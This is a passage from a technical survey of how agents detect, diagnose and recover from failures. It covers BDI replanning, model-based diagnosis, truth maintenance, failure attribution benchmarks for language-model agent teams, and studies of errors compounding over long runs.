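| Deliveries achieved | 20% | about 95% | 61.9% | 19.5% |
| | 80% | about 95% | 26.6% | 8.6% |
| Planner calls per delivery achieved | 20% | 9.91 | 5.62 | |
| | 80% | 11.03 | 19.51 | |
| Activities per delivery achieved | 20% | 15.69 | 21.47 | 28.85 |
| | 80% | 16.88 | 29.31 | 39.04 |

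CAMP-BDI achieved far more deliveries than the replanning system, and its lead grew as failures became more harmful. Damage built up in the replanning system because a damaged truck was more likely to fail again. At 80%, CAMP-BDI also made fewer planner calls per delivery achieved, partly because the replanning agents achieved so few deliveries. In total, CAMP-BDI still made roughly twice as many calls, about 1,050 per 100 attempted deliveries against about 520.

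The experiment favoured prevention, because even in the mildest setting a relevant failure had a 20% chance of causing each kind of harm. If failures did no harm, replanning afterwards could be more efficient. The designer also has to write confidence functions for the basic activities, which requires knowing what makes those activities risky. White and colleagues accept that no agent can foresee every failure, particularly when the world changes during an activity, and recommend combining CAMP-BDI with a method for recovering from failures.

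### Failures that nobody wrote a plan for

The main objection to hand-written recovery plans is that they cover only the failures the programmer foresaw. The courier's Jason program can recover from a missed grasp, but it has no recovery plan for a failed move. If the robot reaches a locked door, it gives up on the delivery, even if the key is hanging on a nearby hook.

One reply is to let the agent call a planner when no stored plan applies. *Planning in BDI agents*, a survey of such systems, describes two ways to do this. The agent can construct a new plan for the goal, or a plan that makes the condition of a stored plan true. For example, the courier could plan to fetch the key and unlock the door, and then use its ordinary delivery plan. PLANEX did something similar when it gave STRIPS the kernels of the old plan as possible goals.

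CANPLAN2 offers a more limited kind of planning. If the programmer writes Plan(*P*), the agent searches its stored plans for a way to carry out *P* and starts only if it finds one that should succeed. This can keep it from choosing a plan that leads to a dead end, such as the locked door. But the search only combines plans the programmer has already written, so the courier will find a way through the door only if one of them includes unlocking it. CANPLAN2 also doesn't repair these planning goals when they fail.

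Calling a planner for every problem is slow, so a robot can use stored plans for familiar failures and a planner for the rest. In *A Multi-Robot Architecture for Continuous Planning and Execution using BDI Agents*, da Silva, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested this division of labour in a simulated hospital. Two patrol robots inspected rooms and two others disinfected them. A robot with a low battery used its own stored BDI plans to recharge. If a room was too dirty to disinfect, a central coordinator called a planner, translated the new plan into the language of the Jason agent platform and restarted the mission from the beginning.

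Da Silva and colleagues ran four versions of the system 30 times each at problem rates of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

| Version | Missions completed |
|---|---|
| neither BDI nor replanning | none |
| BDI without replanning | under 40% |
| replanning without BDI | over 80% |
| BDI with replanning | most, but under 80% |

Da Silva and colleagues report that the full system's success rate stayed constant as the problem rate rose, whereas BDI robots without replanning did worse. However, the problem rate determined how likely a room was to be dirty, so a rate of 100% didn't mean that every action failed. Robots with both BDI and replanning completed slightly fewer missions than those with replanning alone, a difference the researchers attribute mainly to errors in running the simulation. Adding BDI did reduce the number of planner calls and the time missions took, because robots could deal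 with low batteries themselves.

A planner can handle unforeseen failures, but only by using actions described in its model. If the courier's model has no unlocking action, the planner can't include one in a plan. A false description is worse, because the planner will keep using it. Suppose that, in the model, the key on the hook opens the door to room B, but it actually opens a cupboard. The robot fetches the key, fails to open the door and calls the planner again. If the model hasn't changed, the planner can return the same plan.

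## How can the source of a failure be found?

The courier robot with the wrong key will keep fetching it until its model changes. The robot can't work out what to change just from seeing that the door is still locked, because the fault could lie in the key, the lock, its arm or its description of what the key opens. In 1987, Raymond Reiter published a general theory of how to narrow down such possibilities, an approach researchers call *model-based diagnosis*.

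### Conflict sets and the missing parcel

The model describes how each component behaves when it works. A program predicts what it should observe if every component worked, and looks for contradictions with what it did observe. A *conflict set* is a set of components that cannot all have worked, given the observations. A *diagnosis* is a set of components Δ whose failure would remove every contradiction. If ab(*c*) means "component *c* is abnormal", Δ is a diagnosis when

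model ∪ observations ∪ {ab(*c*) : *c* ∈ Δ} ∪ {¬ab(*c*) : *c* ∉ Δ}

is consistent. A diagnosis is *minimal* if dropping any component from it would bring a contradiction back. Reiter proved that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the sets that contain at least one member of every conflict set and nothing superfluous.

Suppose the courier performs pickup, move and putdown without checking its grip sensor. A reliable camera then shows that the parcel is not in room B, and the log shows that the sensor read "empty" just after the pickup. The components are the three actions and the sensor.

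| Observation | What should have happened | Conflict set |
|---|---|---|
| the parcel is not in B | if all three actions had worked, it would be there | {pickup, move, putdown} |
| the sensor read "empty" after pickup | if the pickup and the sensor had both worked, it would have read "held" | {pickup, sensor} |

A program can build the diagnoses by choosing a member of one conflict set and checking whether it also belongs to the other. Pickup belongs to both sets, so {pickup} is a diagnosis by itself. The sensor belongs only to the second, so the program has to add a member of the first. Adding pickup would be redundant because it is sufficient alone, which leaves {sensor, move} and {sensor, putdown}.

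To compare them, the program needs each component's failure rate. Suppose the rates are 0.05 for pickup, 0.02 for the sensor, 0.01 for move and 0.03 for putdown, and that the components fail independently.

| Minimal diagnosis | Probability that exactly these components fail | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| {pickup} | 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.04705 | 98.4% |
| {sensor, putdown} | 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.00056 | 1.2% |
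| {sensor, move} | 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.00018 | 0.4% |

Larger sets, such as {pickup, sensor}, also fit the observations, but including them only raises the probability that the pickup failed to 98.5%. The calculation assumes that every fault would certainly produce what the robot saw. If a broken sensor read "empty" only half the time, the two diagnoses that include a sensor fault would be half as probable.

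One more observation can overturn the ranking. Suppose a technician finds the robot in room B with the parcel still in its gripper. Nothing after the pickup could have put it there, so the sensor was wrong when it read "empty", and the putdown failed to release the parcel. The conflict sets now include {sensor} and {putdown}, and the only minimal diagnosis left is {sensor, putdown}, which previously had a share of 1.2%.

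### Is the action at fault, or the agent?

In *Diagnosis of plan execution and the executing agent*, Roos and Witteveen treat a whole plan as the system and its actions as the components. They describe the world as a set of objects with values, such as the locations of the robot and the parcel. A normal action changes these values in a known way. An abnormal action makes the values it affects unpredictable, as does any later action that depends on those values. A set of actions assumed to be abnormal is a plan diagnosis if the resulting prediction matches the observation for every object whose value appears in both.

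Suppose the courier ends up in room B and the parcel is in room A.

| Actions assumed abnormal | Predicted locations | Is this a plan diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| none | robot in B, parcel in B | no |
| pickup | robot in B | yes |
| putdown | robot in B | yes |
| move | neither | yes |

A prediction that leaves more values open is harder to contradict. If all three actions were abnormal, the prediction would include neither location and would agree with any observation of them. Diagnosis programs are therefore usually designed to favor explanations with few abnormal components. Roos and Witteveen also prefer diagnoses that correctly predict as much as possible. This counts against {move}, which leaves the robot's location open. It doesn't distinguish {pickup} from {putdown}, although a failed putdown in room B could hardly have sent the parcel back to room A. To rule out {putdown}, the designer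 has to describe how a putdown can fail, which Roos and Witteveen's framework allows.

One objection to the usual preference for explanations with few faults is that it makes sense only if faults are independent. Actions in a plan often fail together, since the same agent performs them. Suppose the courier misses three parcels in a row. If each pickup fails independently at a rate of 0.05, the probability of three misses is 0.05³, or 0.000125. If one arm in a thousand is so badly calibrated that it always misses, the probability that the courier has such an arm is 0.001, eight times as high.

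Roos and Witteveen therefore add rules that connect the agent's health to its actions, such as "if the arm is badly calibrated, every pickup is abnormal". A *causal diagnosis* consists of a state of health for the agent and any remaining actions that failed on their own. It can replace three separate faults with one cause and predict later failures. If the courier's three misses were unrelated, it should expect the next pickup to work 95% of the time, but if its arm is badly calibrated, it should expect another miss.

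### Events missing from the log

All of these diagnoses place the fault in the robot or its equipment. But the robot may have delivered the parcel correctly before a colleague moved it to room C. In that case, no component has failed, and recalibrating the arm would waste a technician's time.

Sheila McIlraith's work on diagnosis in the 1990s covers such cases by asking what happened as well as what is broken. It uses the situation calculus. Let *H* be the recorded history, here pickup, move and putdown. A diagnosis is a sequence of further actions *E* that could have followed *H* and would make the observation true in

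do(*E*, do(*H*, S₀)).

If the robot observes the parcel in room C, *E* might contain the single action "colleague carries parcel from B to C". Finding *E* is a planning problem with the observation as the goal, so a planner can search for it.

Many sequences of events can explain the same observation. The colleague might have taken the parcel to room A first, or two people might have carried it in turn. A program can prefer short sequences, or likely ones if it has probabilities, but it can propose only events that the designer has described. The courier's own slips are also missing from its log. Theories of fallible action represent these slips as alternatives to the intended action.

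### Recovering when the cause is uncertain

A robot often has to act before it knows which diagnosis is correct. In *Action Failure Recovery via Model-Based Diagnosis and Conformant Planning*, Micalizio (2011) considers a robot that fails to pick something up and doesn't know whether it can try again or has to repair its arm first.

Micalizio's method finds the possible faults and then uses a *conformant planner*, which looks for one sequence of actions that works from every starting state the agent considers possible. The recovery plan has to repair the fault whichever diagnosis is true, so that the robot can resume its original plan. Suppose the courier can't tell whether its arm needs recalibrating or its sensor needs restarting. If neither operation does harm when it isn't needed, a plan that performs both will work in either case.

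A conformant plan may not exist even when each fault has its own remedy. If recalibrating the arm would crush a parcel stuck in the gripper, the robot needs to check for a parcel before it chooses a remedy, and a conformant plan has no steps that depend on what the robot sees.

In Micalizio's main example, two robots share an office. One must deliver a parcel to a desk, and the other must collect it later. A fault in the first robot's arm makes it fail to pick up the parcel. If it doesn't monitor its actions, it drives to the desk and waits there forever, because it can't unload a parcel it isn't carrying. Only one robot may use the desk at a time, so the second robot is stuck too. Micalizio's recovery plans therefore have to keep the robot's commitments to its teammates and can't use extra shared resources. If the robot can't repair itself, the same planner looks for a way to bring the robot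 to a safe state, where it holds no shared resource.

### Relearning what an action does

The courier with the wrong key, by contrast, has a working arm and sensors but a false description of the unlocking action. *Updating Action Descriptions and Plans for Cognitive Agents* (2023) presents BDI agents that can correct such descriptions. After each action, the agent records how its beliefs changed and whether the expected effects occurred. The log has a fixed length so that occasional failures over a long period don't add up. If the number of logged failures for one action reaches a threshold, the agent stops trusting that action's description.

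In the example, a robot patrols four numbered points. An obstacle blocks the way from point 0 to point 1, and the robot's attempts to steer round it lead to point 3. Later the obstacle grows, and the robot ends up back at point 0.

| Attempt to move from 0 to 1 | Where the robot ends up | Weight as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | point 1 (success) | none |
| 2 | point 3 | 1 |
| 3 | point 3 | 2 |
| 4 | point 0 | 3 |
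| 5 | point 0 | 4 |

The agent gives more weight to recent failures and adds up the weights for each result. "Ends up at point 3" scores 3 and "stays at point 0" scores 7, so the agent now describes the action as changing nothing. A planner then repairs the plans that used the action, for instance by sending the robot from 0 to 3 and then to 1. Similarly, the courier could learn after a few attempts that its key doesn't unlock the door to room B, and the planner would stop returning the same plan.

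The method assumes that the agent can tell whether an action had its expected effects. A courier with a stuck grip sensor would log successful pickups as failures and conclude that picking things up does nothing. It would blame the action for the sensor's fault and replace a true description with a false one. A correct lesson can also go out of date. Once the patrol robot avoids the blocked route, it stops logging new information about that route, so it may never find out that someone has cleared it.

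*Adaptable Beliefs-Desires-Intentions Reasoning* (Stringer, 2025) combined this kind of learning with plan repair and tested the combination in simulated environments. After failures on every available action, the combination increased the number of agents that completed their missions by 55% on average.

### The decisive error

A language-model agent decides what to do next by generating text, usually working from a record of its earlier actions, their results and its own reasoning. Nobody has written a model of what each step should achieve, so a program cannot derive conflict sets. Instead, a person or another language model reads the record of a failed run and judges where it went wrong. Researchers call this *failure attribution*.

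The benchmark Who&When, published in 2025, provides a standard test of failure attribution. It contains 184 records of failed runs by teams of language-model agents, on tasks such as finding information on the web. A hand-designed team called Magentic-One produced 58 of them, and teams assembled by an algorithm produced the other 126. For each record, several experts identified the agent responsible and the step at which it made the *decisive error*, meaning the error whose correction would have made the run succeed. They settled disagreements by discussion.

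Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this definition as a formula. Let *Z* be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and let τᵢ be the run that would result from correcting step *i* and letting the agents continue. If several steps qualify, the benchmark uses the earliest, so the decisive step is

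*i*\* = min{*i* : *Z*(τᵢ) = 0}.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also requires the step itself to be a mistake. Without this condition, the formula could pick out an early step that wasn't a mistake, because an unusually lucky choice there might also have made the run succeed.

The first methods gave a language model the whole record at once, had it check the steps one at a time, or repeatedly asked it which half contained the error. In the results Liao and colleagues list, these methods identified the decisive step in 5% to 7% of the hand-designed team's runs, compared with 4% for random guessing, and in 16% to 18% of the other runs, compared with 19%.

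Part of the difficulty came from how researchers asked the question. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps and reminded the model of the guidance the experts had followed. With these changes, GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-designed team's runs rose from 6% to 24% when it had the whole record and the correct answer to the task.

### From the wrong answer back to its source

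Two methods from October 2026, DeFA and EMFA, trace how information moved through a run. In one Who&When record, agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and at step 19 the team answered five, when the correct answer was six. The table listed *Demon Slayer* tenth, but the second agent left it out and used the eleventh film instead. Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, connected the three steps and identified step 16 as the source of the failure, as the experts had.

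DeFA uses a language model at most stages. It first records which steps used the instructions or results of earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what happened to them in later steps, and tries to determine which correction would have made the run succeed. It divides long records into segments and reads each in full alongside summaries of the rest.

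Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and works backwards through the information that step used. It then works forwards, noting where an error entered and whether a later step corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which the agents repeat themselves without progress. The two searches supply at most four possible sources of the failure, and a language model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed, without rerunning it.

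| Method | Language model | Who&When runs | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 58 by the hand-designed team | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 126 by algorithm-assembled teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | all 184 | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | all 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The two methods used different language models, so the table doesn't show which is better. DeFA's accuracy at finding the step was 48.9% and 50.0% with two other models. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider range for a third method, AgentScope, from 22.4% to 34.5% on the hand-designed team's runs and from 25.4% to 77.8% on the rest.

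Tracing how errors spread seems to help. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps but withheld the connections between them from the final judgement, DeFA's accuracy with GLM-5.2 fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. In long runs, of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the decisive step only 17.2% of the time. Its advantage also shrinks if a near miss is good enough. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within three steps of the error in 72.8% of runs when it read the whole record at once, and in 69.0% when it used DeFA.

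A diagnosis can also help with later tasks. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's analyses of failed runs to revise agents' written instructions for working with spreadsheets. On 100 new tasks, agents did 6 to 15 percentage points better with these instructions than with ones revised by the original method.

### Records with a known error

Every score on Who&When depends on the experts' labels being right. *Who&When Pro* avoids this problem by creating failures in which the location of the error is known. Its designers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserted an error, and let the run continue to failure. They produced 12,326 failed runs this way.

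DeFA found the step in 76.3% to 80.3% of 300 text-based runs from this benchmark. But simply reading the whole record at once also found it in 68.3% to 71.7%, compared with 14.7% to 17.9% on Who&When, so most of the improvement comes from the benchmark. An error inserted into a run that was going well is probably easier to spot than one among the several doubtful steps of an ordinary failure.

### What if several corrections would have worked?

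Suppose a language-model courier misreads "room B" as "room D" at step 4, copies "room D" into its plan at step 7, and drives there at step 9. Correcting any of the three steps would save the delivery. The Who&When rule picks step 4 because it is the earliest, which is sensible if the designer wants to prevent the misreading. If misreadings are unavoidable, checking the plan at step 7 might be the better fix.

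Suppose the courier misreads the room and also, through an unrelated slip, picks up the wrong parcel. Correcting either error alone would still leave a failed delivery, so no step is decisive. Reiter's theory covers this case because a diagnosis can contain several faults. *DCFA* (2026) selects the single step whose correction would reduce the failure most. *POIROT* (2026) instead requires the complete set of faulty agents, and counts an answer as correct only if it matches that set exactly.

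Under other definitions, the source of a failure may be a different error. Bi and colleagues look for the error whose later effects best explain the failure, since capable agents may repair their first mistakes. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) breaks ties in favour of the first point that blocks recovery. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats finding the decisive step and finding the origin of an error as separate questions. Two methods can therefore give different answers for the same record without either being wrong about what happened.

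Experts also disagree about which steps cause a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three experts were asked to mark every step that helped cause the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts and 56.1% by only one. The paper concludes that a failure often has several reasonable attributions. For example, one expert may expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

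The experts' disagreement is good evidence that they have different ideas of a correct run. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a run has a single decisive step, because they could mark as many steps as they liked. The three annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) each had to name one decisive step, and their agreement before discussion was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement on the responsible agent was 0.72. A single step may therefore be a workable label for many runs but a misleading one for others.

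Ma and colleagues looked at 29 of the Who&When records and judged the label doubtful in 14, some of which had more than one of the following problems. In nine, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own plan and errors. In five, the fault involved two agents. For example, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step.

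GPT-5 agreed with the label in only 7% of the doubtful records, compared with 53% of the other 15. There are few records, and Ma and colleagues studied the labels alongside the models' answers, which may have influenced the labels they doubted. Still, a method could score 100% on these records only by reproducing some labels that careful readers reject.

### Testing a diagnosis by running the task again

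An engineer who suspects the courier's arm can recalibrate it and send the robot out again. Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, does something similar for language-model agents. It divides a failed run into separate attempts and proposes an error in each. It tests each proposed error three times by restoring the state just before the error, editing the plan or an instruction, and letting the agents continue.

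DoVer counts the diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three new runs succeed. It counts the diagnosis as refuted if the agents follow the edit in at least two runs but make little or no progress. In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened that file, so telling it to open the file again made no difference.

| Source of the tasks | Attempts tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
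|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench tasks | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Who&When, GAIA tasks | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

A rerun doesn't depend on anyone's label, and it can show that several different edits would each have repaired the same run. But a successful rerun doesn't prove that the edited step was wrong. The edit may have given the agents extra help, or they may have been luckier, since language models don't always produce the same output. If unedited reruns from the same point would succeed 30% of the time, an edit that made no difference would still pass the two-out-of-three test about 22% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). Comparing edited reruns with unedited ones would show how much of the success was due to the edit.

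Reruns also require a saved state to return to. A program can restore a conversation or a browser session, but it can't repair a crushed parcel or take back a sent email. For such failures, an engineer may have only the record to work from.

Many of the inconclusive cases arose because the agents couldn't carry out the edit. In one, the edit was an instruction to jump to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. Ma and colleagues added the missing tool and improved the agent's handling of PDF files. DoVer could then repair this run and two others that had been inconclusive.

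## How does one mistake lead to others?

A plan's later steps rely on the effects of earlier ones, so when an effect doesn't occur, a later step lacks a precondition. Micalizio's *Plan Repair Driven by Model-Based Agent Diagnosis* represents this reliance with *causal links*. Each link connects an action that should make a fact true to a later action that needs that fact. In the courier's plan, one link connects pickup to putdown through the fact "parcel held".

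### The empty grasp, step by step

In the earlier case, the courier's gripper closes on nothing, and the executor records each action's predicted effects as soon as the motors stop.

| Step | Were its preconditions true? | What happens | False beliefs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickup | yes | the gripper closes on nothing | the robot holds the parcel; its hand is full; the parcel has left room A |
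| move | yes | the robot drives to room B | the same three |
| putdown | no, because the hand is empty | the gripper opens and nothing falls out | the parcel is in room B; the parcel has left room A |

The pickup is a *primary failure*, because it failed even though its preconditions were true. The putdown is a *secondary failure*, because it failed only because the pickup hadn't supplied something it needed. The move succeeded, since a robot can drive with an empty hand. A technician can fix both failures by recalibrating the arm, but replacing the part that opens the gripper won't help.

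The mistake also becomes harder to detect. Until the putdown, a touch sensor could have shown that the hand was empty when the robot believed it was full. After the putdown, the robot correctly believes its hand is empty, so the sensor reading now matches that belief. The robot has to look for the parcel to discover its mistake.

Roos and Witteveen account for this kind of spread in their predictions. In one of their examples, one abnormal action makes the results of two later actions unpredictable. Their method can therefore detect that a goal is at risk before the later steps begin.

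### Withdrawing what rested on a false belief

When the courier learns that its pickup failed, it has to correct more than one belief. In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that stores the reasons for each belief along with the belief itself. If the program withdraws a belief, it also withdraws every other belief that no longer has a complete set of reasons. The courier's dependency records might look like this:

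| Belief | Reasons |
|---|---|
| the pickup worked | assumed when the motor stopped |
| the robot arrived with the parcel | the pickup worked |
| the robot is in room B | position sensor |
| the parcel is in room B | the robot arrived with the parcel; the robot is in room B |
| the delivery is complete | the parcel is in room B |
| there is a free space in room A | the pickup worked |

Suppose the robot reads its sensor log and withdraws the belief "the pickup worked". Four other beliefs lose their support, and only the belief about the robot's position remains. If a camera had separately shown the parcel in room B, the belief "the parcel is in room B" would have had a second set of reasons, and the program would have kept both that belief and "the delivery is complete".

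Without these records, the robot might delete only "the pickup worked". It would still believe the delivery was complete, so it would have no reason to go back, and it might try to put another parcel in the occupied space in room A. If it instead deleted everything it had come to believe since the pickup, it would no longer know where it was.

The program also has to check for circular reasons. Suppose it can infer that the delivery is complete from the belief that the parcel is in room B, and vice versa. The two beliefs would then support each other even after the original reasons for them were gone. Doyle's system therefore kept a belief only if its reasons could be traced back without going in a circle.

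Dependency records do not undo actions. If the courier has told the dispatcher that the parcel arrived, it must send a correction. Incomplete records can also cause a program to make mistakes. Once Dudley believed that Little Nell would be safe, he deleted his plan to rescue her because it was no longer justified, but his belief depended on that plan.

Language-model agents usually work from a running text that doesn't record which conclusions depend on which facts, so a correction at the end leaves earlier conclusions in place. *FoE* (2026) describes errors in a model's reasoning as trees, in which each error branches from the nearest earlier error that it reuses. Correcting the root error greatly reduces new errors, while correcting a later one typically fails to stop them if the root remains in the text. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes that an agent's memory should store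 each fact's source, time and dependent conclusions, so that changing a fact invalidates the conclusions that depend on it. This would be a form of truth maintenance, though someone would still have to identify the dependencies correctly.

### One agent's report becomes another's belief

Suppose a second robot has to take the parcel from room B to room C. The courier reports that the parcel is in room B, and the second robot stores this as a belief. It drives there and closes its gripper on nothing. This is another secondary failure, but the second robot has no record of the courier's missed grasp, so it may conclude that its own arm is faulty.

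Micalizio compares the spread of mistakes to a domino effect. An agent in his system can observe at most the direct effects of its own actions, so it must report each outcome to any teammate that relies on it. It counts an action as successful only if all the expected effects hold in every state it considers possible. A courier that thinks its hand might be empty would therefore report a failure. This rule prevents many false reports of success, but an agent may report a failure when the action worked, and its teammates may then replan unnecessarily. Micalizio points to other work that relaxes the rule, letting an agent leave the outcome pending when it can't tell from its observations whether the action succeeded.

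If the courier later withdraws its belief about the parcel, the second robot still has its copy of that belief. To correct the copy, the courier needs a record of whom it told, and the second robot needs a record of what it concluded from the report.

A team can also fail because its members believe different things. Suppose two robots are carrying a table. One believes the door is open and heads for it, while the other believes it is shut and turns to take the long way round. Kalech and Kaminka's *social diagnosis*, which Roos and Witteveen summarise, starts from such incompatible choices. It identifies the agents that disagree and looks for the cause, such as a communication error or, in this case, different beliefs about the door.

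Finding a disagreement doesn't show which robot is right, so one of them still has to look at the door. Social diagnosis also helps little when everyone believes a false report. The courier and the second robot both believe the parcel is in room B, so their plans don't conflict.

How far a bad message spreads depends partly on how a team is organised. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues introduced faults into messages between language-model agents. Across 29,000 runs, 21% of the failures gave no immediate signal. Teams with a flat structure still succeeded in 53% of tasks, because the correct evidence could arrive by another path. Teams that worked in sequence or in a hierarchy succeeded in about 3%.

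### What 99% per step amounts to

Even a small error rate per step can make a long plan likely to fail. If each of *N* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that all of them succeed is *p*^*N*. At 99% per step, a 100-step plan has about a 37% chance of finishing without an error.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task can be before the probability of a flawless run falls to *s*:

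*H* = ⌈ln *s* / ln *p*⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The last column below uses *s* = 0.5.

| Success rate per step | Probability that 100 steps all succeed | Steps before a flawless run is no better than even |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,932 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long, though a test of single steps shows a gain of only 0.9 percentage points. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that short tests can make progress in language models look slower than it is.

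The formula assumes that steps are independent, that the success rate never changes, and that no mistake is ever repaired. Real runs can break all three assumptions, and the result is not always worse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses reasoning traces in which mistakes tended to follow other mistakes. A step was wrong 8.9% of the time after a wrong step, compared with 3.1% after a correct one. If each step depended only on the one before, about 3.3% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. At that rate, 4.3% of 100-step runs would be flawless, compared with 3.5% if errors were independent, so clustering slightly raises the chance of a perfect run.

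Repairing errors makes a large difference to whether an agent can finish a long task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives a simple model in which a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up at each step, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently at each step. If the agent never repairs errors, about 10% of runs last 100 steps without failing. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, about 60% do. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why an agent that makes mistakes fairly often can still finish long tasks.

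### The self-conditioning effect

The courier's putdown failed because something it needed was missing. A language model can also do worse after a mistake even when the next step has everything it needs, simply because the mistake is in the text it is continuing. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*.

One experiment used a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

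Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. This might have happened because the text was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's mistakes. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

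Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the proportion of errors in the history rose. Very large models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

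Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They did not refer back to those answers in their reasoning, which may be why. Asking models to check their previous totals gave mixed results, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in household tasks, which are very different from adding numbers. They used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs without failed actions, but in only 6.7% of those where failed actions and error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Task difficulty could explain much of this gap, since harder tasks lead to more failed actions and are also completed less often.

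They therefore stopped runs partway through and continued each from the same state, with the same number of actions left. In some continuations they first inserted failed actions that had changed nothing in the simulated house. In others they inserted neutral text of the same length.

| Turns inserted | Point in the run | Change with failed actions | Change with neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −4.7 points | −0.9 points |
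| 1 | 50% | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | 25% | −5.7 | −3.8 |
| 2 | 50% | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | 25% | −8.2 | −5.6 |
| 3 | 50% | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Inserting failed actions reduced performance by between 1.9 and 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral text did. This is good evidence that the content of the failed actions matters, but with three inserted turns, about two-thirds of the drop came from the extra length alone.

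A model may also repeat the action that failed. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gave six small models, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters, a choice among four possible calls to a software tool. Adding a failed call and its error message to the model's input raised the average probability of the model choosing that call from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. He attributes 83% of the effect to the call's wording being in the input, and little to any misunderstanding of the error. Describing the failure without quoting the call removed 76% of the effect. The wording had less influence on the larger models in this range, and much larger models may behave differently.

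*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) analyses results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. If attempts were independent, 98.6% of tasks should have succeeded within three attempts, but only 81.2% did. Yang explains the gap with a model in which errors are 7.1 times as likely at each step after a failed attempt. However, differences in difficulty between tasks could produce a similar gap. The 98.6% figure implies that a single attempt succeeds about 76% of the time. If 76% of the tasks always succeeded and the rest never did, only 76% would succeed within three attempts, even though no attempt affected the next.

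Yang recommends clearing the failed attempt from the text before retrying. Gumaan found that clearing it made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because a model that always picks its most probable output will do the same thing again when given the same text. A model that chooses its output partly at random is more likely to do something different.

Sometimes a model carries an old error forward without making any new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number each record as it worked through a list. When its history was left unaltered, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the history, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. It still added one correctly each time, so its later steps would be right by Sinha and colleagues' measure, even though every number it wrote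 was wrong. When Serval put the correct count before each new message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. This resembles the courier's false belief, which leads to further false beliefs through sound steps until something outside the belief store contradicts it.

Other work from 2026 points the same way.

- Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found that corrupting the earlier part of a long answer makes later parts less accurate. What mattered most was how much of the whole preceding answer was correct, rather than the part just before.
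- In *Pigeonholing* (2026), average accuracy was 48% after one earlier mistake in a conversation and 38% after five.
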